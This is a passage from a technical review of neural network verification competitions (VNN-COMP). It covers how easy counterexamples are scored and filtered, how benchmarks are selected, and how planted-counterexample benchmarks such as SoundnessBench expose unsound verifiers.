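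Even a smooth weight gives too many points for a violation that is hard to find with the attack used to set the weight but easy to find with another. In the earlier two-input example with ε = 0.35, a weight based on 100 random samples would award 8.9 points for a violation that one gradient step finds.

DNNF's results contain 13 real cases of this kind, in which PGD found ACAS Xu violations that randgen had missed. These earned DNNF 130 of its 182 points. The written rule mentioned "simple adversarial example generation" alongside random tests, and PGD arguably fits that description. If the organisers had labelled the instances with DNNF's attack, 41 violations would have been worth one point each. With the speed bonuses unchanged, DNNF's score would have dropped from 9.5 to 3.6, and α,β-CROWN's only from 90.7 to 90.1. The choice of labelling attack therefore affected DNNF's score more than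 the choice between awarding one point and zero for easy violations.

A stronger tester existed by the time of the competition. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes FFN, which starts from 150 random samples on ACAS Xu, applies several search methods, and restarts with a new seed if it finds nothing. FFN found a counterexample for every instance that nnenum had declared unsafe. If FFN had been the labelling attack, with enough time for its restarts, practically every violation on ACAS Xu would have been worth one point.

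## Removing easy instances when a benchmark is built

Benchmark designers can also remove easy violated instances before submitting a benchmark. They run an adversarial attack on every candidate instance and discard those for which it finds a counterexample, so the competition organisers don't need a special scoring rule for easy violations.

The main argument for filtering is that computing time is limited. VNN-COMP usually caps the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, so an instance with a five-minute limit uses five minutes of the cap even if every tool settles it within a second. The organisers also pay for the machines. In 2026 the limits of all 30 benchmarks added up to 147.5 hours per tool, and Ladner and colleagues describe the cost of running every submission as high. The benchmark's designer, by contrast, runs a filter only once, on their own hardware.

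An instance that every tool solves also gives no information about which tool is better. The malware-classification benchmark malbeware consists almost entirely of such instances. The minimal tool SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances in 2026, and the top seven tools finished within three points of each other. Its time limits totaled 4.2 hours. Of SuperSimple's 149 answers, 120 were proofs, so filtering with an attack alone would have left most of the easy instances in the benchmark.

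A designer could instead give easy instances shorter time limits, since the rules allow a different limit for each instance. This would save time, but an easy violation would still earn the same 10 points as a hard proof.

### The procedure

For a robustness benchmark, the designer starts with a trained network, a set of test images and a radius ε, and then works through four steps:

1. Run the network on each image and discard the images that it misclassifies.
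2. Attack each remaining image inside its box of radius ε, with a fixed number of steps and restarts. Discard the image if the attack finds a counterexample.
3. Optionally, run a cheap form of bound propagation, such as CROWN, on each remaining image. Discard the image if the bounds prove the property.
4. Draw the required number of images at random from those left, and set time limits that keep the total within the cap.

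A misclassified image is already a counterexample, because the network gets it wrong without any perturbation. Many designers remove only these images. The 2021 marabou-cifar10 benchmark used randomly drawn, correctly classified images with two fixed perturbation radii. α,β-CROWN, which ranked first on that benchmark, found 52 violations and proved one property.

Running the attack before or after calculating the bounds changes only the amount of computation. A sound method cannot prove a property that has a counterexample, so the same images remain either way.

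### cifar10_resnet: an attack without a proof step

The α,β-CROWN team used the attack but not the proof step for cifar10_resnet, a 2021 benchmark with two residual networks (networks in which some connections skip layers). The attack was PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. Bak and colleagues list each network's accuracy with and without the attack, and the share of images that plain CROWN proves robust. From these figures one can work out what would happen to the correctly classified images at each radius:

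| Network | Radius | Attack succeeds | CROWN proves robustness | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 1/255 | 10.1% | 82.5% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 20.8% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 9.7% | 30.2% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-4B | 2/255 | 20.5% | 0.3% | 79.2% |

The team chose a perturbation radius of 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 1/255 for the larger ResNet-4B. CROWN alone would have proved most of the ResNet-2B images robust at 1/255, but almost none of the ResNet-4B images at 2/255, where many instances might have been too hard for every tool.

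The benchmark has 48 images for ResNet-2B and 24 for ResNet-4B, each with a five-minute limit, which exactly fills the six-hour allowance. Without the attack filter, about 12 of the 72 instances would have been easy violations, taking up an hour of the allowance. The filter left in a larger group of easy instances. At the rates in the table, plain CROWN should prove about 32 of the 72 properties, which take up more than two and a half hours of the allowance. There is a case for keeping some of them, because a benchmark that only the two or three strongest verifiers can solve any part of does not rank the others.

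No tool found a violation among the 72 cifar10_resnet instances. α,β-CROWN proved 58 properties, VeriNet 48, ERAN 43 and Marabou 39. The falsifier DNNF also listed cifar10_resnet among its benchmarks but scored no points on it, which is the intended result for a competition between verifiers.

The filter may still have missed some violations. α,β-CROWN left 14 instances unresolved, and any of them could have a counterexample that all the tools missed. The filter would have had to discard about 15 images to leave 72, so the attack caught somewhere between about half of the violations (if all 14 unresolved properties are false) and all of them (if all 14 are true).

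### ViT: a larger attack and a proof step

The same team later built a benchmark from two vision transformers, image classifiers that use the attention mechanism of language models. This time the team removed both the images for which PGD found an adversarial example and those that a CROWN-like method could prove robust. PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, or up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 500 for cifar10_resnet. The team then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

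In 2026 no tool found a violation among these 200 instances. SuperSimple is missing from the results, which means that it settled none of them. This is expected because the filter and SuperSimple both use PGD and CROWN, although SuperSimple may also have failed to process the networks. α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT reported that all 200 hold, and there is no known counterexample to check that against. The benchmark's designers warn that the filtered version may not expose unsound verifiers.

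### ml4acopf: changing the questions

For ml4acopf, the designers changed the properties instead of discarding them. The networks predict how to run a power grid for a given electricity demand. A second part of each network calculates by how much the prediction exceeds physical and technical limits, such as the maximum power flow on a line. The property requires this error to stay below a threshold for every demand in a box around a known case.

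Shrinking the box or raising the threshold makes a violation harder to find, and the designers tuned both against PGD. In their description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the designers claim robustness only against their own simple version of PGD and only for one fixed random seed.

Tuning of this kind raises the share of true properties in a benchmark. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, proving 62 and finding violations in the other six. SuperSimple's PGD found none of these violations, but SobolBox's black-box search found three.

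A filter therefore puts the methods it uses at a disadvantage. If a team filters with its own attack, it removes the violations that its tool would have found first, while a rival with a different attack may still find some of those that remain. Similarly, discarding everything that CROWN can prove takes away a CROWN-based verifier's easiest points. This makes it less worrying that teams often filter the benchmarks on which their own tools compete.

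### OVAL21: a separate radius for each image

The team behind the OVAL verifier built OVAL21, another 2021 benchmark, with a separate radius for each image. It explained that a single radius for all images leaves many properties that every verifier can prove and many that none can settle within the time limit. The team drew ten correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for each of three networks and kept them all.

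Two binary searches, both between 0 and 16/255, set the radius. One finds the largest radius at which a gradient attack with momentum still fails, and the other finds the smallest radius at which bound propagation can no longer prove robustness. Binary search makes sense here because the box of allowed inputs at one radius contains the boxes at all smaller radii, so a counterexample in one box also lies in every larger box, and a proof for one box also covers every smaller one.

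The smaller of the two results is $\epsilon_{lb}$ and the larger is $\epsilon_{ub}$. The benchmark uses the radius

$$\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\epsilon_{lb} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\epsilon_{ub}$$

Suppose the bounds can prove the property only below 0.010, and the attack can find a counterexample only above 0.022. The formula gives 0.018, where neither of these fast methods can settle the property.

The image's critical radius lies between 0.010 and 0.022. If the critical radius were equally likely to fall anywhere in such a gap, two thirds of the OVAL21 properties, or 20 out of 30, would be false. The competition results show far fewer violations. The best-scoring tool in 2021, OVAL itself, settled 14 of the 30 instances and found only two violations. For an unscored rerun of the benchmark two years later, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* lists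 25 proofs and one violation for α,β-CROWN. If the rerun also had 30 instances, at most five of the properties were false.

So the critical radius is usually close to the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds, and most of the gap comes from weak bounds. This fits Mądry and colleagues' view that PGD tends to come close to the worst case. It also means OVAL21 mainly tests how well verifiers can prove properties, although the formula places the radius nearer to the attack's limit.

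The benchmark separated the tools well on proofs. OVAL and α,β-CROWN proved 12 properties each, VeriNet 11, ERAN six, Marabou four and nnenum two. The two violations separated them much less, since five tools found both. A drawback of choosing the radius to make each image difficult is that the share of proved properties no longer estimates how many images a network classifies robustly, as it does with a fixed radius.

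### What survives a filter

The effect of an attack filter depends on how many violations the attack misses. Take 100 instances of which 60 have a counterexample, and an attack that finds 95% of them. It removes 57 instances and leaves 43, of which three, or 7%, are violated. In general, if a share $v$ of the instances is violated and the attack finds a share $r$ of the violations, the violated share among the survivors is

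$$\frac{v(1-r)}{1-vr}$$

A weaker attack that finds 80% of the violations leaves 52 instances, of which 12 (23%) are violated. The designer can count the discarded instances but does not know $r$, because they cannot tell the missed violations from true properties that are hard to prove.

Adding the proof step raises the violated share again. If quickly computed bounds prove half of the 40 true properties in the example, 20 remain alongside the three violations the attack missed, and the violated share rises from 7% to 13%. If the bounds prove 90% of them, it rises to 43%. A filter with both steps can leave a fairly balanced set of hard instances if the attack misses some violations, but the ViT results suggest that the attack missed very few with 1,000 restarts.

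The 2026 results show what SuperSimple's PGD would have left as a filter on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances left | Known violations left | Violated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 418 | 0 | 0% |
| CORA | 54 | 1 | 2% |
| ACAS Xu | 148 | 9 | 6% |
| SAT ReLU | 66 | 16 | 24% |

On safeNLP, the filter would have removed 61% of the instances. The designers could then have raised the time limit per instance from 20 seconds to more than 50 without exceeding six hours in total. That might well have changed the results, because PyRAT failed to prove 31 of the 418 true properties within 20 seconds.

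Even a few violations left after filtering can reveal differences between strong tools. Müller, Brix and colleagues report an example in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), on a benchmark of networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 image classes. α,β-CROWN came first with 69 proofs but found no violations, while MN-BAB and VeriNet found three each. When the organisers ran the benchmark again in 2023, α,β-CROWN again produced 69 proofs and also found three violations.

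### Selecting by run time

Konstantin Kaulen, who designed challenging_certified_training_2026, selected its instances by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them. The benchmark's name suggests a filter against easy instances, but its description doesn't mention an attack.

The benchmark has six image classifiers, each with 10,000 test images. Kaulen set a limit of 1,000 seconds and took from each network two instances solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Of the resulting 60 instances, 18 had timed out. Only 5% of the original 60,000 runs had timed out, so a random sample of 60 would have contained about three timeouts.

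Run time does not show whether an instance was solved by a proof or a counterexample, and easy violations remained in the benchmark. Tools found 12 violations in the 2026 competition, and SuperSimple's PGD attack found 11 of them, taking at most 31 seconds for each. These 11 violations gave SuperSimple a benchmark score of 28.9, although it proved no instances.

Some of the easy violations seem to come from the group that was supposed to be hardest. The competition results appear to list each network's ten instances in order of the four groups. If so, three of the 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out are violated. SuperSimple found counterexamples for two of them in 10 and 31 seconds, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for the same two in 29 and 12 seconds. Vibecheck found one for the third in about four seconds.

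The settings probably explain the difference. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used α,β-CROWN's standard configuration in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the study behind the benchmark's networks. They knew that careful tuning gives much better results, but did not want to favour one training method over another. Competition teams may tune their tools to each benchmark. A timeout with the standard settings is therefore poor evidence that an instance is hard, and running a separate attack on the 18 timeouts would have taken very little compute.

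*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* suggests measuring features of the instance itself, such as the share of unstable neurons. Selection would then depend less on one tool's settings. In the paper's experiments, timeouts could depend on combinations of such features. However, the property held in every instance tested, so the experiments do not show whether the same features can identify an easy violation.

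Selecting for difficulty also changes what the results mean. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 selected instances (37%) unsolved, although it had timed out on only 5% of the full set. The score on the selected instances is useful for comparing tools, but the figure for the full set shows how often verification works on these networks.

### Capping the number of easy instances

A designer can also limit the number of easy instances without removing them all. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) did this after many of the previous year's instances had taken solvers very little time. These solvers handle constraints such as $3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 \ge 2$, where each variable is 0 or 1.

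According to the Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection*, an instance counted as easy if every solver in a small representative group solved it within 60 seconds, when the full time limit was an hour. The group consisted of three solvers that together solved most of the solvable instances, plus the two lowest-ranked general-purpose solvers from the year before. The organisers included weak solvers so that the definition would not depend only on the strongest.

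By this definition, 35.5% of the 20,906 older instances in the decision track and 15.4% of the 15,268 in the optimisation track were easy. The steering committee discussed limiting the share of easy instances to between 10% and 20%, and chose 20%, though not unanimously. The optimisation track already met the limit, so the organisers selected its instances at random. In the decision track, they aimed for three easy and 12 harder instances from each family of similar problems, and adjusted the numbers by hand where a family had too few.

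The cap makes differences between solvers easier to see. The main ranking uses average run time and counts an unsolved instance as two hours, which is twice the time limit. Easy instances add almost nothing to any solver's average. Reducing their share from 35% to 20% raises the share of harder instances from 65% to 80%, which widens the typical gap between two solvers' averages by about a quarter.

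The organisers did not test that year's three new submissions for easiness. All three were for the optimisation track, and the rules limited each submitter to 5% of the selected instances, so at worst 15% of the selection would have been new and easy. If 15.4% of the older instances were still easy, easy instances would have made up about 28% of the selection, well above the cap on them.

This definition of easy is much stricter than the one in an attack filter, because the pseudo-Boolean competition requires every solver in the group to succeed, while a single successful attack is enough to discard a verification instance. The two definitions could give very different results on the traffic sign benchmark. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found most of the benchmark's violations within seconds, but Vibecheck found only 22, PyRAT found one, and no other tool found any. A filter with α,β-CROWN's attack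 could have removed most of the benchmark, whereas at most one instance would have counted as easy if the representative group had included PyRAT.

Designers could combine a cap with an attack filter. In the example with 100 instances, the filter discards 57 easy violations and leaves 43 instances. Putting ten of the easy violations back gives 53 instances, of which 19% are easy and 25% are violated. For its current CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team similarly dropped the instances that CROWN could prove but deliberately kept violated instances, which make up about 18% of the total.

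## Keeping easy violations at full value

Since 2022, VNN-COMP has awarded 10 points for every correct answer, including violations that a simple attack finds immediately. The organisers no longer label instances as easy, and benchmark designers decide whether to filter out easy ones.

### The rule from 2022 to 2026

| Year | Proof | Violation | Wrong answer | Speed bonus | Check on counterexamples |
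|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if easy | −100 | up to 2 | None |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | −100 | up to 2 | Tool must supply a valid one |
| 2023 and 2024 | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | Organisers re-run the network on the submitted input |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | Two rankings, one exact and one with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
| 2026 | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | Exact on the input, tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on the output |

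The rules in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* list the new points but give no reason for dropping the discount. Brix and colleagues mention the change in their review of the first three competitions but do not explain it either. Simplicity may have been one reason, since the organisers automated the evaluation that year and, with a single value, did not need to run an attack to label instances as easy.

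In 2022 only, an easy violation could earn 12 points instead of 10, because the speed bonus still applied and any tool with a quick enough attack could collect it. The competition dropped the bonus in 2023 and raised the penalty to 150. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 edition, which introduced the regular and extended tracks but did not change the points.

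Requiring a counterexample also made it riskier to report a violation. In 2026, David Shriver, one of the developers of the falsifier DNNF, entered a new verifier called Agate, which runs an attack and bound propagation in parallel. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. Ladner and colleagues list 955 wrong answers, 254 correct proofs and no accepted violations for Agate, which scored zero overall.

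### The case for full points

Someone checking a controller before deployment does not know in advance whether a property holds. If it fails, a counterexample is the most useful thing a verifier can return, because engineers can reproduce the failure and retrain the network on it. Easy violations may also be more dangerous, since a failure on 2% of the allowed inputs is much more likely to occur in use than one confined to a tiny region.

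Not every verifier finds these violations. On the CORA benchmark in 2025, the verifiers nnenum, NNV and CORA each proved 19 properties, but nnenum found only 4 counterexamples, while NNV found 57, CORA found 124 and α,β-CROWN found 131. Simple PGD found nearly all the violations on this benchmark a year later, so most of them are probably easy. A score based mainly on proofs would rate nnenum, NNV and CORA about equally, although a user would quickly notice the difference.

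If easy violations earn full points, the organisers also don't have to define "easy", and no tool's score depends on the random seed or number of restarts of an attack used to label instances as easy.

### Violations as a check on false proofs

Violated instances are also the competition's main protection against unsound verifiers. Take a program that answers "holds" to every question without looking at the network. If a share $v$ of the instances has a known counterexample, its average points per instance are

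$$10(1-v) - 150v = 10 - 160v$$

This is positive as long as $v$ is below 6.25%. With the 2022 penalty of 100 points, the limit was 9.1%. The 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues are enough to work out how such a program would have scored on seven benchmarks, counting every violation that any tool found:

| Benchmark | Instances | Known violations | Points for always answering "holds" | Benchmark score |
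|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 100.0 |
| yolo | 72 | 0 | 720 | 100.0 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 0 | 1,940 | 100.0 |
| linearizenn | 60 | 1 | 440 | 73.3 |
| metaroom | 100 | 5 | 200 | 20.2 |
| dist_shift | 72 | 7 | −400 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 29 | −2,640 | 0 |

On ViT, the program would have reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 62.5. The designers of the filtered benchmark warned about this weakness, and it has already mattered in practice. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that the competition version of the verifier Marabou, which finished second that year, was unsound on ViT. Marabou passed part of each problem to an optimisation solver that could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team helped uncover the problem.

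Brix and colleagues proposed requiring every benchmark to include a certain portion of violated instances, at least on average. The 2026 rules do not require this, but some designers include violated instances voluntarily. The α,β-CROWN team kept some in CIFAR-100, about 18% of the total, to help identify unsound results.

These instances revealed wrong answers from NNV in 2025. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 reports turned out to be wrong, and NNV fell from first place on the benchmark to last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. NNV also came first on yolo, where it reported that the property holds on 71 instances, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a violation there, so the results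 don't show whether NNV's extra answers were right.

### SobolBox in 2025

SobolBox, a sampling tool that Sarthak Das develops at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, is the clearest test of the soundness argument. It treats the lowest and highest outputs its search finds as the network's output range. If no output in that range would violate the property, it reports that the property holds.

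Bound propagation computes an output range at least as wide as the true one, so imprecision can only make a proof fail. SobolBox's range is never wider than the true one, so it can wrongly report "holds" if it misses an extreme output. Das calls SobolBox's "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound", and the competition scores them like proofs.

In 2025 SobolBox had 55 wrong answers under exact counterexample checking and 437 with the tolerance:

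| Benchmark | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 1 |
| SAT ReLU | 33 | 33 |
| safeNLP | 21 | 403 |

The errors on SAT ReLU were probably invalid counterexamples, because SobolBox earned no points there for "holds" answers even though half of the properties are true. On safeNLP, 382 of the 795 properties that SobolBox had apparently verified were false, and the tolerance turned those accepted "holds" answers into errors.

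Filtering would have hidden this, because the violations that exposed SobolBox were easy for PGD, though not for a sampling tool. SuperSimple's PGD found every known violation in the 2026 edition, so a PGD filter would probably have removed all 647 violated safeNLP instances, leaving 433 true properties. SobolBox answered 413 of those correctly, so it would have scored 95.4 and placed third of seven. PyRAT, which proved 331, would have scored 76.4.

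Despite the penalty, guessing could still raise a tool's score on some benchmarks. With 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one, answering "holds" raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 93.75%. On its other seven benchmarks in the regular track, SobolBox gave 327 correct "holds" answers and at most one wrong one. It scored 55.2 on nn4sys, ahead of PyRAT, nnenum and NNV, with 107 correct but unproven answers.

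Errors also do limited damage, because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero. The tolerance changed SobolBox's safeNLP total from 6,950 points to −54,170, but the tool's overall score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0. SobolBox finished last in both rankings.

SobolBox gave only two wrong answers in 2026. Its new search mode for binary inputs never reports that a property holds, and its correct "holds" answers in the regular track fell from 740 to 204. It had also stopped entering the nn4sys benchmark, which accounts for 107 of that drop. The rest of the drop suggests that SobolBox now answers "unknown" much more often, which the penalty is meant to encourage.

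### Which counterexamples count

Rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier years, and it caused the gap between 55 and 437 errors. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings and based the official places on the exact one.

The exact ranking gave points for contradictory answers. On CIFAR-100 it credited α,β-CROWN with 29 violations and NNV with 190 true properties, a total of 219 answers for 200 instances, so at least 19 instances must have counted for both tools. Apparently a counterexample that narrowly failed the exact check still earned points for the tool that found it but did not count against other tools. Rounding the inputs may have added to the problem, since gradient attacks tend to end at the edge of the input box, where a tiny error puts a coordinate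 outside.

A tolerance on the input has a more basic flaw, because it changes the property being verified. For example, if the margin is $m(x) = 1.00005 - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, its minimum is 0.00005, at $x = 1$, so the property holds. If the organisers allow inputs up to 1.0001, the minimum drops to −0.00005 and the property has a counterexample. A verifier could then correctly prove the original property while another tool refuted the relaxed one.

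The 2026 rule removes the tolerance on the input. A counterexample that violates the property exactly counts as CORRECT and earns 10 points, and any tool that reported "holds" loses 150 points. A counterexample that needs the $10^{-4}$ tolerance on the output counts as CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. It also earns 10 points, but the other tools lose none.

In the example, the organisers would reject $x = 1.0001$ but accept $x = 1$ as CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, because its margin is within $10^{-4}$ of zero. A tool could therefore still earn 10 points for "refuting" this true property. A verifier that proved the property would also earn 10 points, and the rule would protect it from a penalty.

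The rule also lets a tool keep its 10 points for wrongly reporting "holds" if every known counterexample to the property needs the output tolerance. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that their reference run has rounding errors too.

### Whether soundness requires ten points

The soundness argument is a good reason for including violated instances, but not for awarding 10 points for finding each violation. A program that always answers "holds" never finds a violation, so the reward does not affect its points, and only the penalty for wrong answers exposes it. If the single violation on linearizenn were worth one point instead of 10, the program would still get 440 points. Its benchmark score would rise slightly, from 73.3 to 74.5, because the best tool's total would fall from 600 to 591.

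A lower reward could weaken the check on false proofs if it discouraged tools from reporting violations. A report is worth making only if the chance that the counterexample passes validation is above $150/(150+w)$, where $w$ is the reward. That is 93.75% for 10 points and 99.3% for one. After the rounding problems of 2025 and Agate's bug in 2026, a team might reasonably hesitate at 99.3%. But the organisers do not depend on these reports for easy violations, because the attack that labels an instance as easy has already found a counterexample that they can use to penalise false proofs. Only hard violations need a generous reward, and they earned 10 points under the 2021 rule too.

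Easy violations are also a weak test for any verifier that starts with a good attack. Once the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier stops without running the code that produces proofs. Suppose a bug in a verifier's bound propagation has a 10% chance of producing a false proof on each violated instance, independently of the others. If bound propagation ran on all 33 known violations in the 2026 CIFAR-100 benchmark, the chance of exposing the bug would be 97%. But SuperSimple's PGD found 33 violations there, as many as any tool in the competition, so a verifier with an equally good attack would not run its faulty code on them. This is why SoundnessBench hides its counterexamples from PGD.

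The case for giving easy violations full points depends mostly on the value of counterexamples to users and on the simplicity of the rule. Brix and colleagues say that the competition should help practitioners choose a tool, and practitioners benefit from a verifier that finds violations reliably. But they can run a free PGD attack first and use the verifier only on the remaining instances, so they gain little from a verifier that finds easy violations. The share of easy violations in a benchmark also depends on the perturbation radius its designer chose, which may have little to do with the problems that users bring. Full points are simple to administer, but they make the scores depend directly on that choice.

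### A separate category for falsifiers

Brix and colleagues also suggested a category for falsifiers, to encourage attacks stronger than the standard ones. A separate falsifier ranking would make it easier to change how verifiers are scored, though they did not propose doing so. Violations could keep their full value in the falsifier ranking and count for less in the main one.

A ranking that counted only counterexamples would also remove the incentive for falsifiers to guess "holds". Only one of the 60 linearizenn instances in 2025 had a known violation, so a falsifier that reported only that violation would have scored 1.7. SobolBox scored 100 by also answering "holds" 59 times.

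Testing tools have had very different results in the main ranking. DNNF came last of 12 in 2021, when easy violations earned one point. CGDTest, which searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, came fifth of 11 in 2022, the first year easy violations earned full points. The new rule probably helped CGDTest, though the benchmarks and competitors had also changed.

Specialised falsifiers would not necessarily win a falsifier category. α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations in the regular track in 2026, more than any other tool, while SobolBox found 355 on the 11 benchmarks it entered. The organisers already publish these counts, so they could create a basic falsifier ranking without rerunning any tool. If the ranking led to stronger attacks, the main competition would also benefit, because each new counterexample can expose a false proof. As of 2026 the organisers had not introduced the category,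 and SobolBox still competed against verifiers, finishing 12th of 13.

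## Building instances with known answers or hidden counterexamples

A designer who filters a benchmark with an attack still does not know the answers to the remaining instances. Some designers instead build networks for which the property is known, by construction, to hold or fail, and try to ensure that a quick attack cannot settle the question. Anyone can then check a verifier's answer against the known one, without needing a second verifier.

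### Planting a counterexample

The networks in *SoundnessBench* misclassify one chosen input in a box and, ideally, almost nothing else there. The designers use small synthetic problems. For each network they draw 20 random points with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, give each point one of two labels at random, and put a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around it. No two boxes overlap. For ten of the points, they then do the following:

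1. Pick a random input in the box whose every coordinate differs from the original by 98% to 100% of the radius. This puts the planted input close to a corner.
2. Give the planted input the wrong label.
3. Train the network to output the wrong label there and the correct label at every other input that an attack reaches.
4. Attack the finished network, and keep the instance only if the attacks find no counterexample.

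The other ten points have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The construction does not show whether those ten properties hold, though verifiers later proved many of them.

The training minimises the sum of two losses. The first creates the counterexamples. If $d_i$ is the wrong class's lead over the correct class at the $i$-th planted input, this loss is the average over the ten planted inputs of

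$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01 - d_i)$$

If the wrong class leads by 0.004, the loss is 0.006 and training widens the lead. Once the lead reaches 0.01, the loss is zero and training stops widening it. A standard classification loss would keep widening the lead, and the designers observed that this made the counterexamples easier for attacks to find.

The second loss is adversarial training, which runs PGD in each box and trains the network to classify the resulting inputs correctly. The two aims conflict, and correcting the network at the latest attack points often broke it at earlier ones. The designers therefore keep a window $W_i$ of the 300 most recent perturbations for each point and train on all of them:

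$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n} \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{\delta \in W_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $2n = 20$ original points, $y_i$ is its label, $f$ is the network, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. In tests on four settings of a small convolutional network, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden on average with the capped loss, compared with at most 1.2 with the standard loss. With a window of one or ten perturbations, none stayed hidden.

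For the final check, the designers ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or up to five million gradient steps per instance. This is 50 times as many as the filter for the ViT benchmark used. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Across 26 networks, all 260 planted inputs were misclassified as intended, and the attacks found no counterexample for 206 of the instances.

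The violating regions are tiny. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 away from the planted one. PGD's signed steps tend to end exactly on a corner of the box, which can be up to 0.01 away from the planted input. An attack could therefore reach the right corner out of millions and still miss the violating region.

### The false proofs

The designers gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting the problem, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 competition versions. The published percentages work out to these counts:

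| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The first four rows have the same cause. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it at each position. Both verifiers compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Comparing these two verifiers with each other might never have exposed the bug, because they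 share the faulty code.

Marabou's false proofs included those for 19 of the 20 vision transformer instances with hidden counterexamples. Its developers suspect its interaction with an external optimisation solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

Verifiers rarely found the hidden counterexamples. PyRAT found none of the 206, and the published rates imply that α,β-CROWN found ten when it split on neurons and seven when it split on inputs.

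The designers also inserted bugs into verifiers to measure how large an error must be before the benchmark reveals it. In one test, they made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shrink the input box and the bounds inside the network by a fixed percentage. The first false proof appeared only when this percentage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. In another test, they made the verifiers discard new subproblems at random, and the first false proof appeared only when 38% to 45% were discarded.

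These thresholds are high. Shrinking the box by slightly more than 2% already excludes the planted input, so the counterexample's position cannot explain why 26% was necessary. More likely, these networks are so hard to verify that a slightly faulty verifier runs out of time before it completes a false proof. Passing SoundnessBench is good evidence that a verifier has no large bugs like the pooling error, but a verifier with a small bug could still pass.

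### SoundnessBench in the competition

The VNN-COMP 2025 version contained only violated instances, and teams could learn this from the benchmark's public description. They could therefore pass by setting their tools never to answer "holds" on this benchmark. The original design included ten ordinary points per network to prevent this.

The 2025 totals from Kaulen and colleagues imply that at most seven false proofs on SoundnessBench led to a penalty. Excluding SobolBox, which did not enter SoundnessBench, the tools had seven wrong answers in the whole regular track under exact checking of counterexamples, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. With the small tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 across 16 benchmarks, so it had the best or joint-best result on every one, including SoundnessBench.

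The scoring rules weakened the test because a false proof would have earned 10 points if no competitor had found a counterexample, even though every instance was violated by design. Kaulen and colleagues write that the organisers will explore using known answers as the ground truth, but the 2026 rules still rely on counterexamples from the tools.

For 2026 the designers added a second network and no longer described every instance as violated. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 instances (75%), compared with roughly 5% in the original experiments. Better search methods, different networks and tuning could all have contributed, and the team that develops α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark.

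Teams can also skip the test. According to the lists that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, ACT, Agate, Bright, nnenum and SobolBox did not enter SoundnessBench in 2026. The tools that most needed the test were ACT, which reported that all 200 ViT properties hold, and SobolBox, whose own developer calls its "holds" answers unsound.

### SAT ReLU: logic formulas as networks

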